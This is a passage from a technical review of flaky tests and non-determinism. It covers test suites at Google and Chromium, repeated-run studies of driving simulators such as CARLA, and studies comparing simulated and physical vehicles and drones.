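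Parry and colleagues used the FlakeFlagger data to check whether flaky tests fail independently. For two tests that failed in the sets of runs *A* and *B*, they measured the distance 1 − |*A* ∩ *B*|/|*A* ∪ *B*|, which is 0 if the tests failed in exactly the same runs and 1 if they never failed in the same run. They then grouped tests that were a small distance apart, and accepted the groups only in projects where the groups were clearly separated.

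The study found 45 clusters of flaky tests in 10 projects, averaging 13.5 tests each. The clusters contained 606 of the 810 flaky tests, or 75%. For example, two tests in Apache Ambari failed in exactly the same 8 runs out of 10,000. If the two had failed independently at that rate, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.0064.

Four of the researchers read the error messages and traced 25 of the clusters to network problems and 14 to something outside the project. In one case, an outside web server intermittently returned errors. In another, the build process seems to have downloaded different versions of a library in different runs. Alshammari and colleagues had deleted temporary files and rebooted the machine after every run, which resets much of the machine's state but doesn't affect the network or other people's servers. This may partly explain why outside causes dominate.

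Clustering reduces the information a large suite provides. If 25 tests each failed in 8 of 10,000 runs for unrelated reasons, about one run in 50 would contain a failure. If all 25 failed together because they depend on the same network connection, only one run in 1,250 would. The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to the number of separate chances to notice a problem. However, one repair can fix the whole cluster. Developers at SAP also deal with such clusters. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (2026) examines 127 issue reports for the company's HANA database, each linked to several flaky tests.

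### Retrying, quarantining and deleting

Google's published figures are about ten years old, but they show why large companies automate their response to flaky tests. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. A typical project had around 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release, so a team could expect about 15 flaky results each time it ran them.

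According to a later post on Google's testing blog, about 63,000 tests had a flaky run in one week, less than 2% of the total. This may be lower than the 16% figure partly because it covers only one week, and a test that fails once a month is unlikely to fail in any particular week.

The usual response to a failure is to run the test again. At Google, developers could mark a test as flaky, and the system reported a failure only if the test failed three times in a row. This suppresses random failures that don't indicate a bug, but it also hides intermittent bugs. If a bug makes a test fail with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *k* failures in a row is *p*^*k*. Under Google's rule, the system would report a race condition that makes a test fail one time in ten only once in 1,000 attempts, and one that makes it fail one time in 100 only once in a million.

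Retries also take time. In Micco's example, a 15-minute test really is broken, and the developer has to wait 45 minutes to see it fail three times. Lam and colleagues found that five or fewer reruns were enough to classify a failure correctly at least 82% of the time. The remaining errors can also waste time, because a test that fails in bursts can fail every retry and lead a developer to look for a fault in a change that didn't cause the failure.

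A test that flakes too often may go into quarantine. Google had a tool that automatically removed such tests from the set that could block a change and filed a bug report asking developers to make them more reliable. A quarantined test no longer stops a change that breaks the feature it checks, and Micco acknowledged that quarantine "could easily mask a real race condition" in the code. Deleting the test makes these drawbacks permanent. Luo and colleagues note that developers are reluctant to remove flaky tests because they may still help find bugs.

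### Whether a flaky failure is only noise

All three responses are safest if flaky failures contain no information about the software. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examined that assumption in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The study used results from 10,000 consecutive builds on one Linux test system, covering about 210,000 tests over nine months of 2022. When a Chromium test fails, the system reruns it up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky for that build and lets the build through. If every rerun fails, the build fails, and the study counts the test as having revealed a fault.

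All 10,000 builds contained at least one flaky test. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault in some build, 897 (38.3%) were flaky in at least one other build. In 1,766 (73.1%) of the 2,415 builds with faults, every fault-revealing test had a record of flakiness. A team that ignored all tests with such a record would have missed the faults in those builds.

Haben and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the words in a test's source code whether a failure was flaky. Of the failures it called flaky, 99.2% were flaky, but it also gave that label to 1,768 of the 2,320 failures that revealed faults, or 76.2%. Flaky failures were so common in the data that a program that called every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time and missed every fault. The 76.2% is the error rate of an experimental predictor on fault-revealing failures, not the share of real faults that Chromium's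 developers dismissed.

The study's definition of a fault can also misclassify failures. Haben and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "faults" may be flaky tests that happened to fail six times in a row. But a test that hits a real, intermittent bug usually passes one of the reruns, and they then count the failure as flaky. Even if a bug made a test fail in 90% of independent runs, the test would fail six times in a row only 53% of the time. The study therefore shows that flaky tests can catch consistent faults, but not how many of the 1.8 million flaky failures came from race conditions in the browser.

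Luo and colleagues examined how developers repaired flaky tests in 161 cases. In 38 of them (24%), the developers changed the code under test as well as the test, and 94% of those changes fixed a bug in that code. So a little over a fifth of the flaky tests pointed to a real bug. One of these bugs was in Hive, a data-processing system, where one thread could modify a table of settings while another was reading through it.

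In the other cases, more than three quarters of the total, the repair did not change the software, and engineers who treat flaky failures as noise can fairly cite these cases. A test may fail because an earlier test left a file behind, which may never happen in use. In Chromium, flaky failures outnumbered fault-revealing ones by more than 100 to 1, so nobody could have investigated them all. Micco described the problem as one of false alarms. When a reader of the post asked how many flaky tests were due to real bugs, Google (2016) replied that it did not keep an accurate count.

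Whether a team can safely ignore these failures depends on what the software does. Luo and colleagues' figure of one in five may be too high for flaky tests in general, since developers have more reason to fix the ones that expose bugs. But even a one-in-50 chance of a bug would justify an investigation if the test covers the delivery robot's braking. If a test fails because a reply arrived late, the test's time limit may have been too short, but the robot will get late replies too, and someone should check how it handles them.

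### Tools that vary the order on purpose

Reruns leave the timing to chance, and a failure that finally appears may not recur when a developer tries to examine it. Mozilla developed rr, a free Linux debugger, for work on its Firefox browser. Once rr has recorded a failing run, a developer can replay it exactly, as often as needed. While recording, rr saves everything that enters the program from outside, such as file contents and clock readings. It runs the program's threads one at a time and notes exactly where it switches between them. On replay, it supplies the same data and switches at the same points. In the notation used earlier, rr moves much of *u*, the unrecorded factors, into the recorded inputs *x*.

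Recording can also make a bug disappear, because threads that take turns in a regular way may never run in the order that causes the failure. rr's chaos mode addresses this by giving threads random priorities and varying how long each one runs before the next gets a turn, so a thread may wait far longer than usual. A developer can run a flaky test repeatedly in chaos mode until it fails and then replay the failure.

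Because rr runs one thread at a time, a program that normally keeps eight cores busy takes at least eight times as long. The tool also can't reproduce failures that need two cores to be active at once, such as the kernel bug on PowerPC in which both cores read out-of-date values.

Systematic schedulers search through possible thread orders instead of relying on chance. CHESS, the Microsoft tool mentioned earlier, keeps the search small by limiting the number of preemptions, which are switches away from a thread that could have continued. Two threads with 20 steps each have about 138 billion interleavings. Only 2 of these have no preemptions, because one thread must finish before the other starts. With one preemption, the first thread can stop after any of its first 19 steps, and either thread can go first, which gives 38. Two preemptions give 2 × 19 × 19 = 722. A computer could try all 762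 in seconds. The robot's lost update needs just one preemption, between reading the counter and writing it back, so the search would find it within the first 40 runs.

A completed search also shows that no thread order with up to two preemptions fails for that input, which a set of passed reruns cannot show. Randomised schedulers such as PCT give up this completeness, but they guarantee a minimum chance of finding a bug in each run and can handle longer programs.

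The experiments described earlier suggest that controlling thread order can expose bugs that very long stress tests miss. The main drawbacks are slower execution and the work of bringing every relevant source of timing under the tool's control.

Less demanding methods may be enough for many flaky tests. From reading the code, Luo and colleagues judged that adding a single delay in the right place would trigger the failure in 63 of the 74 cases where a test did not wait properly. They point out that finding the right place could be hard. Haben and colleagues mention a tool called Shaker, which reruns suspect tests while other programs load the machine.

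*Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several newer tools. FlakeScanner tries different orders of events in Android apps, and FlakeRepro helps developers reproduce flaky failures caused by concurrency. Parry and colleagues altered the code under test to provoke non-deterministic results, and according to the review this detected significantly more flaky tests than reruns did.

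### Flakiness in whole systems

Most of this research concerns small tests of single components, but Zhang and colleagues studied complete web services. Programs send requests to these services through interfaces called REST APIs. The researchers used EvoMaster, which is a fuzzer, a tool that generates test inputs automatically. They gave it an hour to write tests for each of 36 APIs and repeated this ten times, both with and without access to the source code. They then ran every test 100 times on each of two Linux workstations.

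They report flaky tests in 31 of the 36 APIs, but that figure includes tests that failed in all 100 runs. On each machine, 20 APIs had tests that passed in some runs and failed in others. EvoMaster takes a test's expected result from the response it received when it wrote the test, so a test that fails every time suggests that something changed afterwards and then stayed the same. Rerunning such a test 100 times on one machine would not reveal that its result can vary.

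Results sometimes differed greatly between the two machines. For the pay-publicapi API, EvoMaster wrote about 60 tests per attempt without using the source code. About 40 of them failed intermittently on the first workstation, and none failed on the second. For another API, proxyprint, the tests written with access to the source code failed 2.9% of the time on one machine and 45.4% on the other.

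Zhang and colleagues inspected almost 3,000 failing tests to find out why they failed. The largest group, 1,161 tests, failed because of differences in the computing environment, but 1,081 of these came from two APIs, where the tests expected an error message in one language and the machine produced it in another. The services had behaved correctly, and the tests' oracle was too strict. Other tests failed because a response contained a memory address or because a database still held data from earlier requests.

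Web services depend on databases, networks and other programs, so they may vary more than a small Java class. Driving simulators also depend on physics and graphics, and they can be flaky too. But both workstations were fast machines running Ubuntu Linux, and neither was serving customers. If the failure rate of the same tests can fall from two thirds to zero between them, neither figure is a good estimate of how often the service would fail in use. The same applies to the rates from Google's test servers and from the 10,000 reruns of FlakeFlagger, which measure variation in the test environments but not in service.

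## Experiments that repeat the same driving test in a simulator

Engineers test self-driving software in simulators because a simulated crash hurts nobody, and because they can in principle repeat a test exactly. They choose the road, the weather and the movements of the other road users, and the software under test drives one virtual car. Most of the factors that go unrecorded on a real street (*u*) therefore become recorded inputs (*x*). The same scenario can still end differently from one run to the next. Variation that comes from the simulator or its host computer is called simulator non-determinism.

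### The simulation loop

A simulated drive runs as a loop. The physics engine moves every object forward by a short time step, and the rendering engine draws the new scene. The simulator turns the scene into sensor data, such as camera images and laser scans. The driving software receives this data and returns a command for the throttle, brakes and steering, which affects the next physics step. With steps of 50 milliseconds, a five-minute scenario repeats this loop 6,000 times.

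Many simulators run on video game engines. CARLA, a free simulator widely used in research, runs on the Unreal Engine. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) explain in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* why this is a problem for repeating tests. Game developers want smooth motion on any player's computer and don't need a repeated action to have the same result. Games therefore often use a variable time step, which sets the length of each physics step to the time the last frame took.

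The length of the simulator's time step can change where a car stops. Suppose a car brakes from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared, and the physics engine holds the speed constant within each step. The correct stopping distance is 10 metres, but the simulated car stops after 10.25 metres with steps of 50 milliseconds and after 10.5 metres with steps of 100 milliseconds. If another program slows the computer during one run and the steps lengthen from 50 to 100 milliseconds, the car may stop up to 25 centimetres further on in the same scenario.

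Testers can remove this source by fixing the time step. In CARLA they can also choose a synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the driving software at each step. Other sources remain:

- Physics, traffic control and graphics run in several threads, so the order of additions can change, and with it the rounding. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding errors repeat exactly as long as the order stays the same.
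- A busy processor interrupts the simulator more often and can reduce the number of physics updates in each pass through the loop.
- Simulated pedestrians search for the shortest route to their destination. If two routes are equally good, the choice may depend on the order in which the program stored them.
- A collision triggers extra physics calculations, which earlier tests of the Unreal Engine had linked to large differences between runs.

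The feedback between driving and sensing can then enlarge a small difference from any of these sources.

### Six scenarios at a junction

Chance and colleagues measured this variation in CARLA at a simulated T-junction. They wrote six scenarios with cars and pedestrians on fixed routes and repeated each one 1,000 times in synchronous mode with a fixed time step of 50 milliseconds. No self-driving software took part, so any difference between runs came from the simulator or the computer. They also ran other programs to load the processor and graphics card to various levels, up to 95%.

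The simulator logged all positions every 0.1 seconds. For each car or pedestrian *a* and each time *t*, the researchers calculated the standard deviation *σₐ(t)* of its position across the runs and reported the largest value in each scenario. They set a tolerance of 1 centimetre. A tolerance of 1 metre would be too loose to separate a collision from a near miss, while a trillionth of a metre would flag harmless differences in computation.

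| Scenario | Largest deviation at any load | Largest deviation at up to 75% load, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | effectively zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | effectively zero | effectively zero |

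The 59 centimetres is a standard deviation from the average path. The mean squared distance between two runs is about twice the variance, so at least one pair of runs must have differed by 83 centimetres or more. A car 83 centimetres to one side may hit a cyclist it would otherwise have missed.

Load and collisions had separate effects. The two scenarios with cars but no collision stayed within the tolerance until the load exceeded about 75%. In the two with a car crash, the deviation exceeded 1 centimetre after the impact even at low load. About five seconds after one car hit the pedestrian, the path of the other car, which had not been involved, also began to vary widely between runs.

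Chance and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the variation. Unreal's own settings for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference. Giving the simulator a higher priority than other programs reduced the variation at 75% load, but not to the level of an otherwise idle computer, and tying the simulator to a single core gave only a 2% improvement. They concluded that testers should keep the load at or below 75% and end each test at the first collision. Those rules make the results more repeatable, but testers then can't see what a car does after a crash, such as whether it stops or drives on.

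In an earlier test of the Unreal Engine, the paths agreed almost perfectly in 997 of 1,000 runs and deviated by more than about 10 centimetres in the other three. A short series of runs can easily miss deviations this rare. If each run has a 0.3% chance of deviating, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no deviation is 0.997^100, or about 74%, in 100 runs and about 5% in 1,000 runs.

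The measure in the table can also hide such rare deviations. If three runs in 1,000 are 10 centimetres off and the rest are identical, the standard deviation is only 0.55 centimetres, which is within the tolerance. So the 0.98 centimetres in the table doesn't mean that every run stayed within 1 centimetre of the average. To check that, a tester needs to look at the run that deviates most.

### Changes in scores and changes in verdicts

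A difference in position matters to a tester mainly if it changes a test's result. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied this with self-driving software controlling the car, in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used CARLA and another simulator, BeamNG, in five set-ups. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for the fifth, which was slow to run, and ran every test ten times.

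Each run received up to four scores, which measured how well the car kept to its lane, how close it came to other cars, how close it came to fixed objects, and how far from its destination it ended up. Each score had a pass threshold. For example, the car failed if it came within half a metre of another car.

Amini and colleagues define two kinds of flakiness from these scores. If a test's ten runs give the scores *f*₁ to *f*₁₀, its soft flakiness is the difference between the highest and the lowest:

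max(*f*₁, …, *f*₁₀) − min(*f*₁, …, *f*₁₀).

A test is hard flaky, or flaky in the usual sense, if at least one score is above the threshold and at least one is at or below it. Suppose the closest distance to another car is 3 metres in one run and 2 metres in another. The test is soft flaky but not hard flaky, because both runs pass. If the distances are 0.6 and 0.4 metres and the threshold lies between them, the test is hard flaky even though the scores differ by only 20 centimetres.

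Hard flakiness varied greatly between the set-ups:

| Simulator | Driving software | Highest share of hard flaky tests for any score |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Built-in autopilot | 16% |
| CARLA | Pylot, several neural networks with a conventional controller | 6% |
| CARLA | Transfuser, a single neural network | 40% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot, town with traffic | 74% |
| BeamNG | Built-in autopilot, empty single-lane road | 1% |

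A test counted as showing soft flakiness if its scores varied by more than 5% of the largest variation in that set-up. The paper's summary gives a range of 4% to 68% of tests, but its detailed results reach 98%, for Transfuser's distance from its destination. These percentages are hard to compare because the threshold differs between set-ups. Transfuser's scores for that distance all fell within a range of 0.08, while BeamNG's covered a range of 2, so a variation that counts in one set-up could be negligible in the other.

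The researchers had tried to prevent this variation. They fixed CARLA's random seeds and the starting state of its traffic lights, and ran both simulators in synchronous mode. They found no variation in Pylot or Transfuser when either received the same input twice, so they attribute the flakiness to the simulators or to the timing between simulator and driving software. Another possible cause is the random noise that both simulators add to every camera image to imitate a real camera. The study did not try to determine how much each cause contributed.

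Some earlier researchers had avoided the problem. According to Amini and colleagues, Birchler and colleagues (2023) excluded the flaky tests they found, between 1% and 5% of the total, and Nguyen and colleagues (2021) reduced flakiness by leaving out traffic lights. Discarding flaky tests makes sense if they show physically impossible events. To check, two members of Amini's team watched videos of ten runs for each of 40 flaky tests from CARLA. They saw something physically impossible in only one test, where the streets vanished from under the car. In 11 others, a car behaved erratically, for example by spinning on the spot. The other 28 showed ordinary driving with different outcomes, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs and avoided it in others.

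The researchers therefore advise against discarding such tests. This seems right for the 28 ordinary cases, in which the car came close enough to a crash for a small disturbance to cause one. It is less clear for the erratic cases, because the researchers think these were probably caused by the simulator's own autopilot, which nobody plans to use on real roads.

They also compared running each of 1,000 random tests once with running each one ten times and keeping the worst score. With ten runs, the number of tests that revealed a failure rose for every score in the CARLA autopilot and BeamNG set-ups. For the distance to fixed objects, the CARLA autopilot failed 122 tests with single runs and 888 with ten, while in BeamNG the number rose only from 325 to 328. Ten runs also took ten times as much computing time, and a tester could have used the extra time to run 9,000 new scenarios.

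For the distance to other cars, the CARLA autopilot failed none of 1,000 single runs, but 645 of 1,000 tests when each ran ten times. Those 645 tests contain at least 645 failed runs out of 10,000, or about 6.5%. At that rate, 1,000 single runs should produce about 65 failures, and the chance of none is practically zero. The later runs of a test may have differed systematically from the first, perhaps because the simulator carried over state from the previous run, or the two experiments may have differed in some other way. Consecutive runs may therefore not be independent here, just as with ordinary test suites.

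To save computing time, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a test's settings and first result whether its score would vary. Their program then reran only the tests that seemed likely to be flaky, which took about 3,600 to 4,400 simulations instead of 10,000. It found worse scores than running each test once did, but not as bad as those found by running every test ten times. They trained a separate classifier for each pair of simulator and driving software because they did not expect a classifier trained on one pair to work for another.

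### Forty scenarios with more than one result

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, used longer scenarios from a public benchmark for CARLA. They cut the benchmark's half-hour drives into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each one ten times. A neural network called TransFuser++ drove the car. After each run, they counted eight kinds of violation, including collisions, running red lights and getting stuck. They treated two runs as having the same result if all eight counts matched, even if the car had taken slightly different paths.

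In 88 scenarios, all ten runs gave the same result. The other 40, or 31% of the total, gave at least two different results, and 12 of these gave three or more. The true share of scenarios that can vary is probably higher, because ten runs will usually miss a result that occurs once in 100 runs.

The number of collisions with other vehicles varied most, with an average standard deviation of 0.30 per scenario, compared with 0.09 for running out of time and less for every other violation. The number of collisions with pedestrians never varied. Osikowicz and colleagues conclude that CARLA is too unreliable for testing whether a car avoids other vehicles. A tester could still estimate the collision rate by running a scenario many times, but not from a single run.

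Scenario 61 shows how much the results can vary between runs. The test car approaches a four-way stop junction and meets a red car. In one run, neither car could move, and the simulator recorded a blocked vehicle. In another, the test car crossed safely. In a third, it tried to cross and hit the red car. In a fourth, the two cars were stuck for a while as traffic built up, then the test car pushed forward and hit the red car and a motorcyclist. The researchers suspect that slight differences in the vehicles' positions led to these outcomes. A tester who ran the scenario only once could have recorded any of the four, including a pass.

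Scenario 8 produced five different results, more than any other, but here the variation came from the test oracle rather than the driving. A simulator bug let the car drive through a street barrier in every run. Its movements looked the same each time, but CARLA recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions. The researchers suspect a known fault in that version's collision sensor, which could report several collisions in one frame.

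The same team also ran 200 scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and each scenario gave the same result every time. They then compared the position of every vehicle at every step and found that the runs were identical. This is much stronger evidence than matching violation counts, because it would have revealed small differences in position even if they had changed no result. The team first had to restart the environment before each run, because MetaDrive did not reset itself properly when they ran several scenarios in sequence as the guidelines recommended.

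### Why the rates differ

Osikowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their results, 40 of 128 scenarios in CARLA and 0 of 200 in MetaDrive, are not a fair comparison of the two simulators. TransFuser++ does not run easily in MetaDrive, so they used a small neural network that comes with that simulator. The MetaDrive scenarios also had no pedestrians or cyclists and tested only four requirements. Still, the MetaDrive result shows that a simulator can be fully deterministic, at least for scenarios of this kind.

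The studies of CARLA also differ in ways that affect the rates. Chance's team used version 0.9.6, and Osikowicz's team used version 0.9.10.1, which had the faulty collision sensor. Chance's cars followed fixed routes for 10 to 20 seconds. Cars in the other studies reacted to what their sensors detected, and the benchmark scenarios lasted about five minutes, so a small difference had more time and opportunities to grow.

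The share of flaky tests also depends on the driving software. Pylot and Transfuser drove in the same simulator on similar tests, but the highest share of hard flaky tests was 6% for Pylot and 40% for Transfuser. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot's conventional controller corrects some of the errors its neural networks make when the camera images vary, while nothing corrects Transfuser's output.

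The studies also differ in what they count as a different result. If a car runs one red light in each of nine runs and two in the tenth, the violation count has changed, so Osikowicz's team would include the scenario among its 40. A test that fails any car that runs a red light would fail all ten runs, so it would not be hard flaky. Conversely, if a car's closest distance to another varied from 3 metres to 1 metre, Chance's team would consider that far outside the tolerance, but the violation counts would be identical. A rate of 31% in one study and 6% in another therefore doesn't show that one set-up is five times as variable as the other.

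None of these rates predicts how often a real car would behave differently in the same situation, because the variation comes from the simulator, the computer and their timing. Differences on a road have other causes, such as weather and other people, and may differ in size or affect other manoeuvres. Establishing how well simulated results match those of physical vehicles requires experiments with both. Simulator non-determinism can still reveal scenarios in which a small disturbance changes the outcome, and an engineer would have reason to try those on a test track.

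### Restarting a manoeuvre halfway

Repeated tests all begin from the same starting point, but a car in use can meet a hazard at any point in a manoeuvre. If a car brakes safely from 30 metres per second, a tester might assume that it can also brake safely from every lower speed it passes through as it slows. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) checked this assumption for eight openly available autopilots.

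They call an autopilot determinate if it continues a manoeuvre in the same way when a test restarts it from a state partway through. For braking, let *V*(*v*, *x*) be the speed that remains after the car has braked from speed *v* over distance *x*. The autopilot is determinate if, for any further distance *d*,

*V*(*v*, *x* + *d*) = *V*(*V*(*v*, *x*), *d*).

A car that always brakes at a constant rate *b* meets this condition. Its speed after distance *x* is √(*v*² − 2*bx*), so the remaining speed is the same whether the test treats the braking as one stretch or two.

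A deterministic autopilot could repeat a test perfectly a thousand times and still be non-determinate, meaning that it behaves differently when the test starts halfway through. Li and colleagues found that all eight autopilots were non-determinate in basic acceleration, and all except the LGSVL simulator's autopilot were non-determinate in braking. Four of the eight, including LGSVL's, consist of separate modules, and the other four are neural networks that turn sensor data directly into driving, so the problem isn't limited to one type of design.

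Apollo, an autopilot made of separate modules, needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started braking at that speed than when it had slowed to it from 30. For Autoware, another modular autopilot, the difference was 22 metres. These differences far exceed the centimetre-scale variation that Chance's team found before collisions, so simulator non-determinism is unlikely to explain them.

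In one test, CARLA's autopilot was about 11 metres from the point where its path crossed that of an approaching car. It accelerated from 5 metres per second and crossed safely. After the first 2.7 metres, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the other car was 20.75 metres from the crossing point. When the researchers started a new test from exactly that situation, the autopilot accelerated more gently and the cars collided.

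A likely reason is that the test recorded the vehicles' positions and speeds but not everything in the autopilot's memory. Many controllers keep a running total of past errors, for example, and some perception software uses earlier images. A restart clears that memory. If this is the reason, then in the notation used earlier, part of the starting state *s* was missing from the record and had become part of *u*, so the new test differed from the original in a way that its description did not show. Li and colleagues recommend that developers make autopilots determinate by using a single rule to calculate each new state from the current state of the car and its surroundings. Otherwise, they argue, checking even a simple requirement such as stopping before an obstacle might take an infinite number of tests.

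### Shrinking a failing scenario when the result varies

When a complicated scenario fails, engineers often look for a smaller one that fails in the same way, because it is easier to understand. They remove a vehicle or shorten the route and run the test again. If it still fails, they keep the change and try another, and if it passes, they undo the change.

This procedure assumes that if the scenario passes after a piece is removed, that piece was necessary for the failure. Suppose a scenario fails in 30% of runs and an engineer removes an irrelevant parked car. A single run will still pass 70% of the time, leading the engineer to wrongly conclude that the car mattered. Nine independent runs would show at least one failure about 96% of the time, but at five minutes per run, they would take 45 minutes for every piece the engineer tries to remove.

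Repeated runs can also cause the opposite mistake. Suppose removing a cyclist cuts the failure rate from 30% to 2%. Nine runs still have about a 17% chance of including a failure, and if one appears, the engineer keeps the change. The smaller scenario is then harder to study than the original because it fails only about once in 50 runs. To avoid this, the engineer needs to compare how often the two versions fail, not just check whether the smaller one can fail.

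Some indirect evidence suggests that smaller scenarios give more repeatable results. Amini and colleagues used the same simulator and autopilot in both of their BeamNG set-ups. For lane keeping, 67% of tests were hard flaky in the town with traffic, compared with 1% on the empty single-lane road. They did not create the simple tests by shrinking failed ones, and the two set-ups measured lane keeping slightly differently, but the result suggests that removing other vehicles can remove much of the variation.

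Simplifying a scenario may also change what the autopilot does. Li and colleagues tested LMDrive, one of the neural-network autopilots, as it joined a main road with another car approaching 35 metres away. LMDrive merged ahead of that car. When they added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car should have made no difference. An engineer who removes a seemingly irrelevant vehicle may therefore end up with a scenario that fails reliably for a different reason. The engineer has to check that the autopilot makes the same mistake as before.

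## Comparisons of simulators with physical vehicles, and what robotics engineers report

A simulator can give the same result in every run and still not match what a physical vehicle does. Agreement between runs is called precision, and agreement with the physical vehicle is called accuracy. The researchers who repeated runs in CARLA and MetaDrive measured only precision, because they compared simulated runs with other simulated runs.

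Suppose the delivery robot brakes from 1.5 metres per second when a shopping trolley is 50 centimetres ahead. The simulator models dry paving, on which the robot slows at 5 metres per second squared and stops after 22.5 centimetres, so the simulated robot passes the test every time. On wet leaves the real robot slows at only 1.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 75 centimetres to stop and hits the trolley at about 0.9 metres per second.

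More runs don't help. Let *m* and *σ* be the mean and standard deviation of the simulated stopping distance, and *μ* the mean distance on the real pavement. The average of *N* independent runs then has an expected squared error of

(*m* − *μ*)² + *σ*²/*N*.

With *σ* = 2 centimetres, averaging 100 runs reduces the random error to 0.2 centimetres, but the average is still 52.5 centimetres too short. A simulator with the right mean and *σ* = 20 centimetres would be ten times less precise but much more useful, because the random error after 100 runs would be about 2 centimetres.

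Engineers call the difference between simulated and physical behaviour the reality gap. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (2024), a paper on small drones, proposes to measure it by correlating records of simulated and real flights. A correlation coefficient would not be enough by itself, because it ignores constant offsets. If a real drone always flies 30 centimetres closer to a wall than the simulated one, the two sets of distances correlate perfectly.

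*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (2026) gives the example of a Crazyflie, a very small drone, following a wall. Its developers assume in both the software and the simulation that its position estimate will stay accurate enough to keep it at a safe distance. In operation, the drone repeatedly hits the wall while its controller calculates that the distance is safe. A test oracle that used the same position estimate would make the same mistake.

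### A small car and its simulated copy

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran the same tests on a physical car and in a simulator to measure the reality gap for self-driving software. They used the Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale model, on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They matched the simulated camera to the real one, calibrated the steering and built the virtual track from a photograph. The car only had to stay on the track, with no traffic, at up to 1.4 metres per second.

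Three neural networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, turned camera images into steering angles. The researchers trained two versions of each network, one on 30 laps that they drove by hand in the simulator and one on 30 laps of the real track. Each version then drove 50 laps in the setting where it was trained without leaving the track.

The steering angles showed no statistically significant difference between the two settings, but the cars' positions on the track did, and the physical car corrected its steering more often and more sharply. A tester who looked only at steering angles would have judged the simulator to be accurate. (The physical car could not measure its own position, so another neural network estimated it from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres.)

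The researchers then made the driving harder by altering the camera images digitally as the car drove. They used 19 kinds of alteration at five strengths with each network, which gave 285 tests, and ran each test for one lap in each setting. Adding up their results by type of alteration gives:

| Alteration to the images | Tests | Passed in the simulator | Passed on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
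| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Fog, frost, snow or rain | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Loss of detail, such as compression | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are close, but individual tests often gave different results. Stocco and colleagues followed up 86 tests that the car passed in the simulator. The physical car failed 25 of them, and in 21 of those it left the track and did not return. Failures of this kind rose from 152 in the simulator to 191 on the real track. The researchers also scored how badly each lap went, and the score was the same in both settings for 165 tests, worse on the physical car for 76 and worse in the simulator for 44. The physical car did worse mainly with blur and with changes in brightness, contrast or saturation, and passed slightly more often with the other three types.

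The simulator overstated the harm from deliberate attacks. Stocco and colleagues calculated patterns that would make a network steer the wrong way and added them to the images. The simulated car passed 4 of 36 tests with these patterns and the physical car passed 14, and no attack did more harm on the real track than in the simulator. The researchers suggest that noise in real images makes the attacks less effective.

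Each test ran for only one lap in each setting, so some of these differences may come from ordinary variation between runs rather than the reality gap. If a lap fails with probability *p* in both settings, two single laps disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 42% for *p* = 0.3 even if the simulator is perfect. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 18 passes to 7 when the brightness, contrast or saturation changed. The two versions of each network were also trained on different images, which may explain some of the gap.

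The researchers suspect physical causes, including friction, battery voltage, sudden changes in light and the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels, which the simulator left out. They did not test these causes separately. The fog and rain in their tests were digital effects, so the study can't show how well simulated fog matches real fog.

A physical test took about five minutes, so Stocco and colleagues looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat physically. They ran each image through the network many times with random parts of the network switched off, and used the spread of the steering angles to measure the network's uncertainty. Repeating only the passes with above-median uncertainty would have required 42 physical tests instead of 86 and would have caught 21 of the 25 failures. The four missed were 16% of the failures, though the paper describes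 them as 5% of the tests, and in all four the car left the track for good.

### Rebuilding real drone flights

Drones record detailed logs, which engineers can use to compare a real flight with a simulated one. Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023) explain in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that sending the simulated drone the commands from the log is not enough to reproduce the real flight, because the two drones may differ in weight, motor power and sensor accuracy, and the real one also meets wind. If both receive a command to fly forward at full power, and the simulated drone accelerates at 5 metres per second squared but the real one at only 4.5, they will be 25 centimetres apart after one second and a metre apart after two.

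Their tool, SURREAL, therefore searches for simulator settings that reproduce the recorded flight. It changes one setting, such as the position of an obstacle, runs the simulation and keeps the change if the simulated path moves closer to the real one. If the match gets worse whichever way the setting is changed, the tool tries a smaller step. Once it has a good match, it varies the scenario to find similar but more dangerous ones. Khatiri and colleagues report that they replicated a real flight accurately and then found similar simulated flights in which the drone became unstable or crashed.

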